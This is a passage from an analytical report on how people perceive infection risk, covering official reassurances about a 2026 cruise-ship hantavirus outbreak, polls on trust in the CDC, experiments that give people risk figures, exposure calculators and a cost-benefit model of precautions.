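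In Viscusi's model, a woman who guesses 10% and gives equal weight to an official figure of 0.5% ends up at 5.25%. If a reminder of officials' past mistakes makes her give their figure only half as much weight as her own guess, she ends up at (2 × 10% + 0.5%) / 3 ≈ 6.8%. For a man who guesses 0.1% and hears an official figure of 5%, the same change in weight lowers the final estimate from 2.55% to about 1.7%. Lost credibility can therefore raise or lower estimates, because it leaves people closer to their original guesses.

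It may also be reasonable to give less weight in April to an official who was wrong in February, unless the evidence changed in between and the official explains how. The experiment can't show whether such an explanation helps, because participants read about a politician who had dismissed the danger, not scientists who had revised a forecast. It also measured beliefs about national deaths, which people may revise more readily than their estimates of their own infection risk.

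The best-known evidence on leaders who play down a disease comes from Brazil, where President Jair Bolsonaro publicly dismissed the danger of COVID-19 and spoke against isolation in March 2020. Nicolás Ajzenman, Tiago Cavalcanti and Daniel Da Mata used location data from more than 60 million mobile phones to compare how behaviour changed over time in places where he had strong support and places where he had less. In an invented example, the share of people staying at home rises from 20% to 45% where the president is unpopular and from 20% to 40% where he is popular. If the share had been changing at the same rate in both kinds of place before he spoke, the difference of five percentage points is the estimated effect of his words.

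The researchers found no significant difference between the places before his statements. Afterwards, people in the areas that supported him stayed at home less than people elsewhere. Other events in the same weeks, such as the restrictions that mayors and governors were announcing, could have contributed if they affected his supporters differently. The timing still makes his statements a likely cause.

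As with the viewers of *Hannity*, these data show what people did, but not how likely they thought they were to catch the virus.

### Admitting uncertainty

An official who doesn't know how far a disease will spread can say so or give a confident answer anyway. Some people favour confidence because they fear that the public will trust an uncertain expert less, and that anyone who dislikes a precaution will use the doubt as a reason to ignore it. Others argue for openness because people will soon find out if the confidence was false, and will then lose even more trust.

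Experiments give the first group little support, at least on trust. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 participants in total. Participants read facts on subjects such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement of how uncertain the numbers were. Those who read about the uncertainty noticed it, but they trusted the numbers and the source only slightly less. Most of this drop in trust came when the uncertainty was stated in words, for example that a number could be somewhat higher or lower. A numerical range reduced trust little or not at all.

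John Kerr and colleagues tested a broader kind of openness in 2022. British participants read either a persuasive message or a balanced one that set out benefits, risks and gaps in the evidence. They found the balanced message about as trustworthy as the persuasive one for COVID-19 vaccines, and more trustworthy for nuclear power. On both topics, people who had started out neutral or opposed found the balanced message more trustworthy. Officials most need to persuade these people, so those who hide the drawbacks may lose trust without gaining anything.

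In earlier research on weather forecasts, Joslyn and colleagues found that people understood forecasts that gave a probability, such as a 30% chance, and trusted them more than forecasts without one. People were also more willing to take precautions when the forecaster acknowledged the uncertainty. The researchers suggest that people may respond the same way to information about the risk of COVID-19 infection, since they know that going to a family party is not certain to make them ill.

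The analogy with weather forecasts is weak because people see hundreds of them and soon learn roughly what a 30% chance of rain means, but they get no such practice with a new disease. As Joslyn and colleagues point out, the chance of infection also depends on how many people nearby have the virus and on how everyone behaves. An honest forecast in early March 2020 might have had to range from well under 1% of the population to more than half. It is unclear how people would have used such a range. An anxious reader may take the upper end as the estimate, and one who wants to travel may take the lower end.

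A range leaves room for later revision, however people read it at first. If officials predict 20,000 deaths and later predict 60,000, they seem to have changed their minds, but if they had first predicted between 10,000 and 100,000, the second forecast would refine the first. Rafkin and colleagues' experiment suggests that this could protect the credibility of later figures, though it didn't test ranges.

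### Hantavirus on a cruise ship, 2026

In May 2026 officials had to explain a frightening disease that was very unlikely to reach most people. Passengers on the cruise ship MV *Hondius* had fallen ill with Andes virus, a hantavirus. People normally catch hantaviruses from infected rodents, but Andes virus is the only one known to also spread from person to person.

Health officials quickly reassured the public about the hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship. On 7 May, WHO said that the outbreak posed a low global risk and was "not the start of another COVID pandemic", according to UN News' *Hantavirus outbreak on cruise ship not 'another COVID', WHO says* (2026). The next day, it called the risk to the general population "absolutely low", according to UN News' *Wider hantavirus outbreak risk is 'absolutely low', insists UN health agency* (2026). The US Assistant Secretary for Health described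 the risk as "very, very low" in ABC News' *Officials give update on Americans returning from hantavirus cruise ship* (2026). Iceland's Chief Epidemiologist told the public not to be concerned in *Hantavirus infections linked to cruise ship*, which also listed a European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control assessment that the risk for Europe was very low.

Nobody attached a number to any of these labels, so a listener couldn't tell whether "absolutely low" was lower than "very low". The officials also seem to have been judging slightly different things. On 28 May WHO (2026) rated the risk as moderate for people who had been on the ship and low globally. Its listed reasons for the global rating included that the virus spreads only to a limited extent between people, that the disease can kill 40% to 50% of patients, and that it has no specific treatment. The last two facts make the outbreak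 more serious but don't make infection more likely, so the global rating seems to combine the chance of infection with its consequences.

WHO described the general public's probability of infection as low. In the same assessment, it called the probability of infection uncertain when explaining why it wanted strict precautions for people who might have been exposed. The two statements are compatible, because WHO could be fairly sure that a person in Ohio would not catch the virus and still not know how likely a passenger's cabin mate was to catch it. But a reader who saw only one of the statements would have got quite a different impression from a reader who saw both.

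WHO did give numbers for people in quarantine. It estimated that the probability of safe release was 96% after 42 days, compared with 91% after 35. This presumably means that 96% of infected people would have fallen ill by day 42. Someone could easily misread it as a 4% chance that a released passenger was carrying the virus. If one in 20 of the people in quarantine had caught it, the chance that a person who was still healthy on day 42 would fall ill later was only about 0.2%:

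(0.05 × 0.04) / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.04) ≈ 0.2%.

The reassurances proved correct. In its final report on 2 July, WHO (2026) counted 13 cases, 12 of them confirmed, and three deaths. All 13 people had travelled on the ship, and none of their contacts elsewhere caught the virus. An official in CDC's *Transcript* (2026) of a 24 June briefing says that nobody under monitoring in the United States had developed the disease. The infection risk from this outbreak was practically zero for anyone who had not been aboard or near a patient.

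Many people were concerned even though the CDC was describing the risk to the public as low. KSL's *Poll* reports that, of 802 registered voters surveyed in Utah between 15 and 18 May, 17% were very concerned about the outbreak and another 39% were somewhat concerned. Concern was higher in cities (70%) than in rural areas (43%), although hantavirus infections are most common in the countryside, where people encounter more rodents. City dwellers may have been thinking of a virus that spreads through crowds, as COVID-19 did.

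These answers don't show that people overestimated their infection risk. The pollsters asked how concerned people were about the outbreak, and a person can be concerned for the passengers, or about what might happen next, without expecting to fall ill. Ipsos' *More people feel threatened by hantavirus than COVID* found that 56% of Americans considered hantavirus a low threat. The same share of Utah voters was at least somewhat concerned, so if the two groups were similar, some people must have been concerned about the outbreak while considering the virus a low threat.

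Ipsos found that 68% considered COVID-19 a low threat, 12 points more than for hantavirus. This ranking is wrong for the risk of infection, since COVID-19 was still circulating everywhere and no one in the United States had caught Andes virus from the passengers. But it is right for what would happen to an infected person, since three of the 13 *Hondius* patients died and most Americans had already survived COVID-19 by 2026. Respondents had to decide for themselves what "threat" referred to, which is the same problem as with "risk" in the British messages.

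Memories of 2020 probably contributed too. In NPR's *COVID is shaping Americans' reaction to Ebola and hantavirus* (2026), the physician Amesh Adalja says that people lump outbreaks together because they fear another event that would upend their lives. WHO answered that fear by insisting that this was not another COVID, but it also brought the comparison to mind. No one seems to have tested which effect was stronger.

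### Strict measures and calm words

People can also learn about a risk from what governments do. NPR's *White House response to hantavirus and Ebola contrasts with COVID criticisms* (2026) reports that the US government placed two passengers under mandatory quarantine and wanted round-the-clock guards for some of those quarantining at home. Someone who heard about these measures might well have doubted that the risk was very, very low.

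Officials can reassure the public and impose strict measures without contradicting themselves. The public faced so little risk partly because the authorities were isolating the few people who might have been infected. WHO gave a similar explanation for its own advice. Precautions for a small number of people impose little burden, while an infection could be fatal. If an official announces a quarantine without this explanation, people have to guess whether to believe the reassurance or the alarm that the quarantine suggests.

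The second outbreak that month was of Ebola, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and its danger was spread very unevenly. The epidemiologist Caitlin Rivers told NPR that she was very concerned about it "as an epidemiologist" but "not worried as a mom", because she didn't expect it to affect her community. CIDRAP's *People with Ebola pose little risk to public in US, experts say* made the same point about patients treated in the US. The US government nevertheless banned travellers from countries where Ebola was spreading, and blocked infected Americans from coming home for treatment. *Whose fears count?* (Grais, 2026) argues that responses to such outbreaks increasingly depend on whose fears decision-makers put first.

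Polls on Ebola measured opinions about the government more than estimates of risk. SSRS (2026) surveyed 1,321 American adults for the health policy organisation KFF between 25 and 30 June. It found that 38% thought the government was doing too little to prevent an outbreak in the United States, 23% thought it was doing enough, and 39% weren't sure. A person who answers "too little" may think an outbreak is likely, or may just distrust the administration. KFF (2026) also reports that four in ten adults thought the country was less prepared for a pandemic than in 2020.

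### What trust can explain

Americans trusted health officials less in 2026 than they had a few years earlier. In a February survey of 1,650 American adults by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 60% were confident that the CDC provided trustworthy public health information, down from 67% a year earlier and 76% in February 2024. The share who were very confident fell from 31% to 13% over the two years. Two-thirds had confidence in career scientists at the federal health agencies, but only 43% had confidence in the agencies' leaders.

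Other polls give a lower level, and one gives a much steeper fall:

| Poll | Question | Trust or confidence in the CDC | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg, February 2026 | Provides trustworthy public health information | 60% | 67% in February 2025 |
| Harvard and de Beaumont Foundation, March–April 2026 | Trust in its health recommendations | 50% | 77% in spring 2025 |
| KFF, summer 2026 | At least a fair amount of trust in its health information | 51% | Similar in January 2026 |

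The second poll, SSRS's *Trust in CDC has fallen dramatically in the last year* (2026), reports a fall of 27 points, almost four times the fall Annenberg measured over roughly the same year. Part of the difference may come from the order of the questions. In PBS's *Only half of U.S. adults trust the CDC's public health recommendations*, Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who directs the Annenberg center, points out that the question about the CDC followed two openly political ones, which makes partisan answers more likely. Still, in all three polls, at least four in ten Americans now doubt the agency.

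Political loyalty explains part of the trend. According to KFF (2026), Republicans and Democrats both trusted the CDC's information about the virus at the start of the pandemic. Republicans then lost much of their trust, and Democrats lost some of theirs after Trump's re-election. By the summer of 2026 the two groups were fairly close, with 58% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans trusting the agency (KFF, 2026). These changes followed who was in government at least as closely as the accuracy of the CDC's statements about infection.

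Trust should affect how much weight people give to an official statement, and the experiment by Rafkin and colleagues supports this. The same "low risk" message will therefore change a trusting listener's estimate more than a suspicious listener's. A suspicious listener relies on what she already thought. After COVID-19 her estimate may be high, so distrust in 2026 could have left some people too worried, although in 2020 it was more often used to explain why people weren't worried enough.

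In March 2020, the CDC had not given a percentage for the risk of infection, so even people who trusted the agency had to make their own estimates. Distrust can't explain why those estimates were so far apart, because trust in the CDC was high among both Democrats and Republicans at the time.

Trust also doesn't guarantee that people act on an estimate. In Joslyn and colleagues' experiment, conservatives perceived about as much risk as liberals but were much less willing to take precautions or support the government's measures. Other surveys from 2020 found that Republicans rated their own risk lower, so the pattern isn't universal. Where it holds, a more credible official might change what people do without changing their estimate of the risk.

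Who delivers a message may matter as much as which agency issues it. In the KFF poll, 86% of adults trusted their own doctor for health information. The de Beaumont Foundation's *Poll* (2026) found that 70% trusted their local health department, 20 percentage points more than trusted the CDC. A doctor who says the risk from a new virus is low is more likely to be believed than an agency, but "low" is still vague, and the patient has to guess whether it means 1 in 100 or 1 in a million.

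## Does giving people accurate figures correct their estimates?

Replacing vague labels such as "low risk" with accurate figures only partly corrects people's estimates. In a test in Japan in April 2023, people who read the official infection rate as a percentage gave much lower estimates of their own risk than people who read nothing, but their median estimate was still seven times the official rate. Reading the same fact as a number of cases made almost no difference to people's estimates.

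### How the experiments work

In an information-provision experiment, researchers randomly divide respondents into groups, show the groups different information, and then ask everyone the same question. One group usually gets no information. Random assignment should make the groups alike in every other way, so the information most likely explains any clear difference in their answers.

Some researchers also ask for an estimate beforehand, which lets them measure how much of the gap each person closes:

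share of gap closed = (first estimate − second estimate) / (first estimate − figure shown).

In the example of Viscusi's model, a woman reads an official figure of 0.5% and lowers her estimate from 10% to 5.25%, halfway to that figure.

People may change their estimate after seeing an accurate figure without changing what they believe. Someone who has just read 0.5% may write 0.5% because it is the last number she saw, much as Lichtenstein's participants stayed close to the example death toll they had read. She may also guess what the researchers hope to find and try to please them. Their purpose is easy to guess when they ask the same question just before and after showing her a figure.

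When people sincerely change their estimates after seeing an accurate figure, the change can still fade after a week of other news. Researchers can check for this by surveying them again later. By then, people have probably forgotten the exact figure and what the researchers seemed to want, so they are also less likely to repeat the figure without believing it or to answer in a way meant to please the researchers.

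### The same fact as a count and as a percentage

Chiba, Haganuma and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting COVID-19 Risk Misperceptions via Information Provision*, surveyed 10,008 Japanese adults between 25 and 27 April 2023, when infections were low. They divided them into four groups of 2,502:

- One group read nothing.
- One read that Japan had confirmed 226,007 new cases between mid-March and mid-April.
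- One read that the infection rate over the same month was 0.18%.
- One read a pessimistic outlook with no risk figures. Cases were rising, experts had mentioned a possible ninth wave larger than the eighth, and the fatality rate had gone up in the eighth.

Everyone then estimated their infection risk over the next month by choosing one of nine ranges, from under 0.001% to 50% or higher. The researchers put the real risk at 0.35%.

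| Information shown | Median estimate | Said 5% or more | Said under 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.42% | 46.8% | 17.4% |
| Number of cases | 4.31% | 46.4% | 16.5% |
| Percentage | 1.25% | 32.6% | 21.6% |
| Pessimistic outlook | 6.44% | 54.9% | 14.1% |

The count and the percentage are equivalent, since 226,007 was 0.18% of Japan's population of about 124.5 million. Anyone who knew the population could have used the count to calculate the figure given to the percentage group.

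Chiba and colleagues suggest that a large count can look alarming even when the risk is small. Two other explanations are possible. The Japanese news had reported case counts for three years, so people may have learned little from another count. Also, only the percentage group saw an infection figure in the same units as the answer options, so only they could copy it as their answer.

Copying can't explain most of the answers. A respondent who copied 0.18% would have chosen the range from 0.1% to 1%. The medians and shares in the table imply that about 27% of the percentage group chose an answer between 0.01% and 1%, compared with about 14% of those who read nothing. Reading the percentage therefore nearly doubled the share of answers in this range, but most people who read 0.18% still answered far above or below it.

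An American experiment also suggests that figures change people's estimates even when there is no number to copy. In May 2020, Joslyn and colleagues told some participants that 0.3% of people under 50 who tested positive had died, and 4.0% of older people. Participants then marked how likely they were to die if infected on an unnumbered line from "impossible" to "certain". The average mark among those given the figures was 32% of the way along the line, about a fifth lower than the 40% among people who had read nothing. In Japan, reading a fatality rate of 0.17% lowered the mean estimate of fatality risk by a quarter, from 7.5% to 5.6%. In both studies, the figures lowered the average estimate but left it far above the real risk.

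Percentages also made large underestimates more common. The share of people who put their infection risk below 0.01% rose from 17.4% to 21.6%, although those shown the percentage had just read a figure at least 18 times as high. If the percentage had simply corrected estimates, it would have raised the lowest answers as well as lowering the highest. Some respondents may have taken 0.18% to mean practically no risk and chosen a range near the bottom.

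How much the percentage helped depends on the benchmark, which is based on confirmed cases. If testing found between one in four and one in 7.7 infections, as the CDC estimated for the United States earlier in the pandemic, the real risk was between 1.4% and 2.7%. The percentage group's median of 1.25% would be slightly too low, and the median of those who read nothing two or three times too high, rather than 13 times.

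On the same assumption, anyone who fully believed the 0.18% figure would have underestimated their risk by a factor of 8 to 15. The figure excluded undetected infections and covered the previous month, which had half as many confirmed cases as the month that followed. Respondents who gave a higher number therefore had some justification, though probably few of them knew about these problems with the figure.

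The pessimistic outlook, by contrast, was a reasonable warning about the coming months, but it made people's estimates for the next month less accurate. A ninth wave came in the summer, and the researchers' monthly benchmark had reached 2.72% by late August. But the question covered late April and most of May, when the benchmark was 0.35%.

Giving respondents the percentage lowered the mean estimate by about 7.8 points among those who knew someone who had died of COVID-19, compared with 2.6 points among everyone else. The first group also started with much higher estimates, which had more room to fall. Chiba and colleagues did not question anyone again, so nobody knows whether the lower estimates lasted beyond the survey.

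### News statements after the emergency

On 8 May 2023, less than two weeks after this survey, Japan moved COVID-19 into the same legal category as seasonal flu, which officially ended the public health emergency. Chiba and colleagues ran a second experiment in their August survey of 5,000 adults, near the peak of the ninth wave. Respondents estimated their infection risk for the next month twice. Between the two estimates, four groups of 1,000 each read one real news statement from July, and a fifth group read none.

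| Speaker | Statement | Effect on mean estimate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Director of a Tokyo clinic | Patient numbers match the peak of the eighth wave, and medical care is starting to collapse | +0.45 |
| Hospital in Okinawa | Rising infections could make the medical system collapse | −0.33 |
| Shigeru Omi, head of a government advisory committee on COVID-19 | Infections will probably keep rising | +0.43 |
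| Shigeyuki Goto, the minister responsible | Patient numbers have not risen sharply, and this is not a ninth wave | −0.63 |

None of these effects was statistically significant, and all were small compared with the mean first estimate of 9.65%. With groups this large, an average effect of more than about 1.7 percentage points is unlikely. In April, the pessimistic outlook had raised the mean by 2.9 points.

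Chiba and colleagues offer two explanations. The April outlook may have been more pessimistic than the August statements, or the public may have become less responsive to news about the virus. They think the May reclassification may have been a key reason for any drop in responsiveness, because it signalled that the emergency was over.

There is reason to doubt that the reclassification was the cause, because every group in the August experiment saw numerical risks, including the group that read no news statement. Before the first question, all respondents read that the monthly infection risk had been 2.77% in July 2022 and 0.83% in October 2022. Before the second, they read that it had been 0.21% in April 2023. In the earlier experiment, people who read the pessimistic outlook saw no such figures. If percentages affect estimates as strongly as that experiment suggests, they may have limited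 any further effect of the news statements.

The researchers partly checked for this. In one variant they left out the two figures before the first question, and in another they left out the first question as well. Without a first question, respondents couldn't stick to an earlier answer or guess the purpose from seeing the question twice. The main result was the same in both variants. But the researchers describe no other changes, so every group still read the 0.21% figure just before the news statement, and no group saw a statement without a percentage beside it.

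The August experiment also can't show whether people had stopped responding to accurate figures, because none of its four statements included a figure for the risk of infection. A percentage like the one given in April might still have corrected people's estimates.

The situation had also changed. In April infections were near a low point, so a warning about the next wave was new information. By August that wave was under way, the statements were about a month old, and many respondents had probably already taken the rise in infections into account. The end of the emergency may have made people less responsive, but researchers could have isolated its effect only by showing the same text under the same conditions before and after 8 May, at similar levels of infection.

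### Worse than flu or milder than SARS

Officials and journalists often explain a new disease by comparing it with a familiar one. *Coronavirus Perceptions and Economic Anxiety* (Fetzer, Hensel and colleagues, 2020) tested two such comparisons on 915 Americans on 5 March 2020. Some participants read that the death rate from the coronavirus was "20 times higher than for the flu", and the rest read that it was "5 times lower than for SARS". Both statements came from the same estimate. If flu kills 0.1% of patients and SARS killed 10%, both give the coronavirus a death rate of 2%.

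People who read the comparison with flu expected the crisis to be more severe for the United States than people who read the comparison with SARS did, by 0.23 standard deviations. They also worried more about their own finances, by 0.16 standard deviations, which is about the size of the gap between Democrats and Republicans. Every participant read one of the comparisons, so it isn't clear whether the flu comparison made the virus seem worse or the SARS comparison made it seem milder.

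In the same survey, the median participant thought one patient would infect 10 other people, while scientific estimates at the time were around two. Fetzer and colleagues told a random group the scientific figure. This group worried slightly less about their own finances (by 0.09 standard deviations) but about as much as before about the American economy. In other experiments, Abel and colleagues gave people estimates of fatality risk, and Akesson and colleagues gave them estimates of contagiousness.

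The figure of two may have reassured people because they didn't realise how quickly a disease spreads when each patient infects two others. On 16 March the researchers asked another 1,006 Americans about an imaginary disease that each patient passes on to two people the next day. They asked how many people would have caught it by day 20, starting from one patient. The median answer was 60, and the correct answer is 1,048,575.

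A person can therefore correct one belief and end up further from the truth overall. If she lowers her estimate from 10 new infections per patient to two, but thinks that this rate leads to only 60 cases in 20 days, she may become too calm. She would also need help working out how cases grow, such as the step-by-step calculation that Lammers and colleagues gave their participants.

None of these studies measured perceived infection risk. Fetzer and colleagues asked about the severity of the crisis and about economic worries, and people may worry about losing their jobs without expecting to catch the virus. However, the flu and SARS experiment showed that two accurate statements based on the same figure can leave people with different impressions of a disease.

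### Figures and an imagined dinner party

A probability may have more effect if people can picture what it means. To test this, Sinclair, Hakimi and colleagues (2021) recruited 735 Americans for an online experiment, reported in *Pairing facts with imagined consequences improves pandemic-related risk perception*. Bates describes the steps in Duke University's account of the work, *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks*.

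Participants rated how risky 15 activities were, such as shopping for groceries or getting a haircut. A quarter of them then imagined giving a dinner party for friends and relatives they named. In the scenario, one guest coughs at the table and tests positive three days later, and the host has to call everyone else. Another quarter imagined the same thing happening to a stranger. A third group read about a family of rabbits that felt ill after eating bad vegetables, and the last group did no imagination exercise.

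Next, participants guessed the probability that at least one person in a group from their area had the virus, for groups of 5 to 500 people. They then saw estimates based on current figures for their county. Someone who had guessed 19% might see an estimate of 33%. Finally, they rated the activities again.

People who had guessed too low saw more risk in almost all of the 15 activities, and people who had guessed too high saw less risk in 12 of them. The more a figure surprised people, the more they changed their minds, and imagining a COVID-19 scenario beforehand strengthened this effect. The changes were still there one to three weeks later and lasted best among people who had imagined their own friends and relatives.

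This is better evidence of correction than the Japanese experiment, because people revised their estimates both up and down. The feedback told participants whether their estimates were too high or too low, so anyone who wanted to please the researchers knew which way to change their answers. But that motive should have weakened after a few weeks.

The study can't show how accurate people's estimates became. There is no correct value to check a risk rating of 3 out of 5 against, so we know only that people's ratings moved in the right direction. Some may have moved too far or not far enough. The study also can't show the effect of giving people figures rather than none, because all the groups appear to have received the county figures. Comparing the groups shows only what imagination added to the effect of those figures.

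Imagination can also raise estimates that are not too low. A companion study compared the exercise's effects across ages in 546 people aged 18 to 81. In *Risks, real and imagined*, a commentary on the study, Bulley and Schacter (2021) report that one to three weeks after the exercise, people aged 60 or over who had imagined their own dinner party saw more risk in everyday activities than older people in the comparison groups, and said they had looked up more information about local risk. But their estimates were no more accurate, and older people learned less from the feedback than younger people.

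Bulley and Schacter warn that the exercise may have made older people more cautious whatever their real risk was. They also cite a study in which people rated their risk of catching COVID-19 lower after imagining a pleasant trip. Both effects fit the memory model of Bordalo and colleagues, in which events seem more likely when they are easier to imagine. Imagining an infection should therefore help people who underestimate their risk and mislead those who overestimate it, unless a local figure corrects their estimate.

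### Exposure calculators

Participants in these studies guessed whether anyone in a group had the virus, not whether they would catch it themselves. The COVID-19 Event Risk Tool, a Georgia Institute of Technology website, showed how likely it was that someone in a group had the virus, for every county in the United States. More than 16 million people used it between July 2020 and January 2022, according to *Communicating COVID-19 exposure risk with an interactive website counteracts risk misestimation* (Sinclair, Taylor and colleagues, 2023).

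The website started from a county's confirmed cases and used antibody surveys to add the infections that testing had missed. Users chose the size of an event, and a map showed the probability that at least one person attending had the virus. The method is the same as for the gathering of 20 people in England.

With 1% infected and 50 people present, the probability is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39.5%.

This is exposure risk, which equals infection risk only if an infected guest is certain to infect everyone else. Suppose a woman meets 50 other guests, each with a 1% chance of being infected, and each infected guest has a 2% chance of infecting her. Each guest then adds 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 to her risk, so her total infection risk is about 1%.

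| Other guests | Chance that at least one has the virus | Her infection risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 2.0% |
| 200 | 86.6% | 3.9% |

If she mistakes the 39.5% for her infection risk, she will overestimate it about fortyfold. Respondents in Bundorf and colleagues' survey may have made a similar mistake about grocery shopping. Their average answer was 40%, which could be a reasonable estimate of the risk of exposure in a busy shop in a badly hit area.

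Exposure risk is also a poor guide for large events because it can't exceed 100%. With 1,000 guests, it is almost 100% whether 1% or 5% of the population has the virus, although the infection risk is much higher at 5%.

The formula assumes that guests are a random sample of the county and that one guest's infection is unrelated to another's. But people with symptoms may stay at home, and couples infect each other. If the 50 guests are 25 couples, and in each couple either both have the virus or neither does, the exposure risk falls from 39.5% to 22%.

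The microCOVID calculator, which volunteers launched in 2020, estimates the risk of infection. It multiplies the chance that a companion has the virus by the chance of catching it from them if they do, which depends on masks, distance, ventilation and time. It gives the answer in microCOVIDs, each a one-in-a-million chance of infection.

In the example, each guest adds 200 microCOVIDs of risk, so a party with 50 guests carries about 10,000, or a 1% chance of infection. The combined chance of infection from several small risks is close to their sum, so users can treat microCOVIDs as a budget. Someone willing to accept a 1% infection risk over a year can take on about 200 microCOVIDs a week, and the party would use up the whole year's allowance.

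The chance of transmission is the least certain part of such a calculation. In 2021, Joslyn and colleagues wrote that scientists agreed distance, masks and being outdoors lowered the risk, but couldn't yet say by how much. If the true chance in the example were 6% instead of 2%, the infection risk at the party would be about 3%, while the exposure risk would still be 39.5%.

*Predicting COVID-19 Transmission* describes a plan to compare attending a three-hour concert for 5,000 people at the Royal Albert Hall in London with what people would do otherwise.

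The model in *Predicting COVID-19 Transmission to Inform the Management of Mass Events* estimates how many people in a concert audience are contagious, then how the virus would spread in the hall, and then compares the risk with that of not holding the concert. The same comparison is useful for smaller events, since someone who skips a party may spend the evening in a crowded pub instead.

### What users of the website learned

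Sinclair and colleagues added a quiz to the Event Risk Tool and studied 11,169 users between September 2021 and January 2022. Users estimated the exposure risk in a coffee shop with 20 people, a grocery store with 50, a cinema with 100 and a graduation ceremony with 1,000. They then saw the tool's estimates beside their own.

The 4,841 people who took the quiz underestimated the risk by only 2.5 percentage points on average, because large errors in both directions partly cancelled out. Averaged across the four questions, about 37% of people's estimates were more than 10 points too low, and 28% were more than 10 points too high. People tended to overestimate the risk in the coffee shop and underestimate it in the cinema and at the graduation, perhaps because they didn't realise how quickly the chance of meeting an infected person grows with the size of a crowd.

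After seeing the answers, users said on a five-point scale whether they were now more or less willing to attend events. Those who had underestimated the risk became less willing, by 0.51 points on average, while those who had overestimated it didn't change. In the 2021 experiment, by contrast, people who had overestimated the risk came to see most activities as less risky.

Even people whose guesses were roughly right became 0.28 points less willing to attend. The quiz had largely confirmed what they believed, so correcting their estimates can't explain much of this change. Thinking about infection for a few minutes may have made them more cautious, or they may have wanted to appear responsible. Every user saw the answers, so there was no comparison group to separate these effects from the effect of the figures.

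Despite the study's title, the researchers didn't test whether users' estimates became more accurate. They analysed only each person's first quiz, and the question afterwards was about willingness. The results show that many people misjudge exposure risk even when they visit a website about it, and that seeing the answers makes some of them more cautious.

### How long a correction lasts, and when it is needed

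Few researchers have checked whether corrected beliefs last. The follow-up was one to three weeks in the 2021 experiment, and the longest was two months, in *Personalized feedback about immunity corrects risk misestimation and motivates vaccination* (Sinclair, Taylor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers told American participants how well protected against COVID-19 they probably were. This feedback brought perceived risk closer to the real risk, and the changes in belief were still there at the follow-up. Material from a national public health organisation did not bring perceived risk closer to the real risk.

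A lasting correction is useful only while the figure remains true. Confirmed cases in the United States rose fivefold in the three weeks from 20 December 2021, as the Omicron variant spread. If a woman had learned just before then that 1% of people in her county had the virus, she would have estimated an 18% risk of exposure at a gathering of 20 people. If infections also rose fivefold, the correct estimate three weeks later was 64%. The more closely she kept to the old figure, the more she would have underestimated the risk. Immunity usually changes more slowly, so a belief about it can stay roughly correct for longer.

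Quiz users tended to overestimate exposure risk when few people had the virus and to underestimate it when many did, as Viscusi's model predicts for people who give too much weight to their earlier beliefs. In November and December 2021 they overestimated the risk at all but the largest events, perhaps because of news about Omicron and the coming holidays. At the height of the wave in January they underestimated it. Seeing the correct answers made users less willing to attend events, and this effect was largest during the wave.

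Current figures are most useful when infections are rising fast, which is also when estimates go out of date soonest. A calculator that relies on confirmed cases may underestimate risk if a wave overwhelms testing, because testing then detects a smaller share of infections and the old correction for missed cases becomes too small.

Repeated feedback in Japan had no consistent effect on behaviour. *Individual feedback on risk for acquiring SARS-CoV-2 infection failed to change future* reports surveys from 2021 and early 2022 in which some people received feedback on their infection risk. Between February and April 2021, people who received feedback had 1.5 times the odds of moving to high-risk behaviour compared with those who didn't. They were more likely to move to low-risk behaviour between July and October, but less likely to over the following months. The feedback may have reassured people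 at some times and alarmed them at others, though the results don't show what people believed.

### People who choose their own information

In most experiments, researchers show people a figure. Outside these experiments, people choose what to read, and those who look for a figure may respond to it differently from those who don't.

Lin and Tung (2026), in *Self-selection of Information and Belief Update*, separated people's choice of what to read from the effect of reading it. In November 2021 they asked 1,066 people in Taiwan how effective and safe they thought five COVID-19 vaccines were, and which vaccines they wanted to read about. Some then received the reports they had chosen, while others received reports on three vaccines picked at random. This let the researchers see how people responded to information they would normally have skipped.

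People preferred to read about vaccines they already considered effective. They also changed their beliefs more after reading a report they had chosen than after reading one they hadn't, even when the reports differed from their earlier beliefs by the same amount.

This doesn't necessarily mean people are stubborn. In Lin and Tung's model, as in Viscusi's, people move further towards a new figure if they were less certain beforehand or consider the figure more precise. These people also have more reason to look the figure up, because they expect to learn more from it.

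If the same holds for infection risk, studies of people who visit a risk website will overstate how much its figures would change other people's beliefs. Users of the Event Risk Tool were clearly not typical, since people submitted 2.8 times as many quizzes from counties that voted Democratic in 2020 as from counties that voted Republican. Guesses were about equally accurate in both, but in more Republican counties, learning that a guess was too low or too high had less effect on people's willingness to attend events.

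Experiments that show everyone a figure have a different limitation, because they measure the effect of reading it rather than of publishing it. In April 2023, reading the percentage lowered people's mean estimate of infection risk by about three points. If a fifth of the population had seen the figure in the news and responded in the same way, the national average would have fallen by about 0.6 points. The fall would be larger if the people who most overestimated their risk looked the figure up, and smaller if they avoided it.

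## Do more accurate estimates lead to better decisions?

Someone who learns that her infection risk is lower than she thought has less reason to protect herself. A more accurate estimate can therefore lead her to take fewer precautions, which may be the right decision for her but harm the people she infects.

### When a precaution is worth taking

In the simplest economic model, a person takes a precaution if the harm she expects it to prevent exceeds its cost:

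reduction in infection risk × harm if infected > cost of the precaution.

In an invented example, a woman thinks her risk of infection over the coming month is 10%. Skipping parties would halve it. She would pay $2,000 to avoid an infection, and missing the parties is as bad for her as losing $60. Skipping them is therefore worth 5% × $2,000 = $100 to her, which is more than $60, so she stays at home. Then she learns that her risk is only 0.8%. Skipping the parties is now worth only 0.4% × $2,000 = $8, so she goes.

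That is a better decision for her, but the calculation leaves out anyone she might infect. Suppose that if she caught the virus, she would pass it to two older people, who would each pay $10,000 to avoid it. Staying at home then prevents an expected harm of

0.4% × ($2,000 + 2 × $10,000) = $88,

which is more than the $60 it costs her. Her inflated estimate had led her to the decision that was best overall, though for the wrong reason.

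The result depends on the numbers. If the parties were worth $150 to her, going out would be best even after counting the harm to others. The benefit of staying at home would also be smaller if the two older people were likely to catch the virus from someone else anyway. Precautions that involve little expense or discomfort are still worth taking after she corrects her estimate. For example, a mask that halves her risk, and whose price and discomfort she values at $3 in total, is still worth wearing when the risk is 0.8%.

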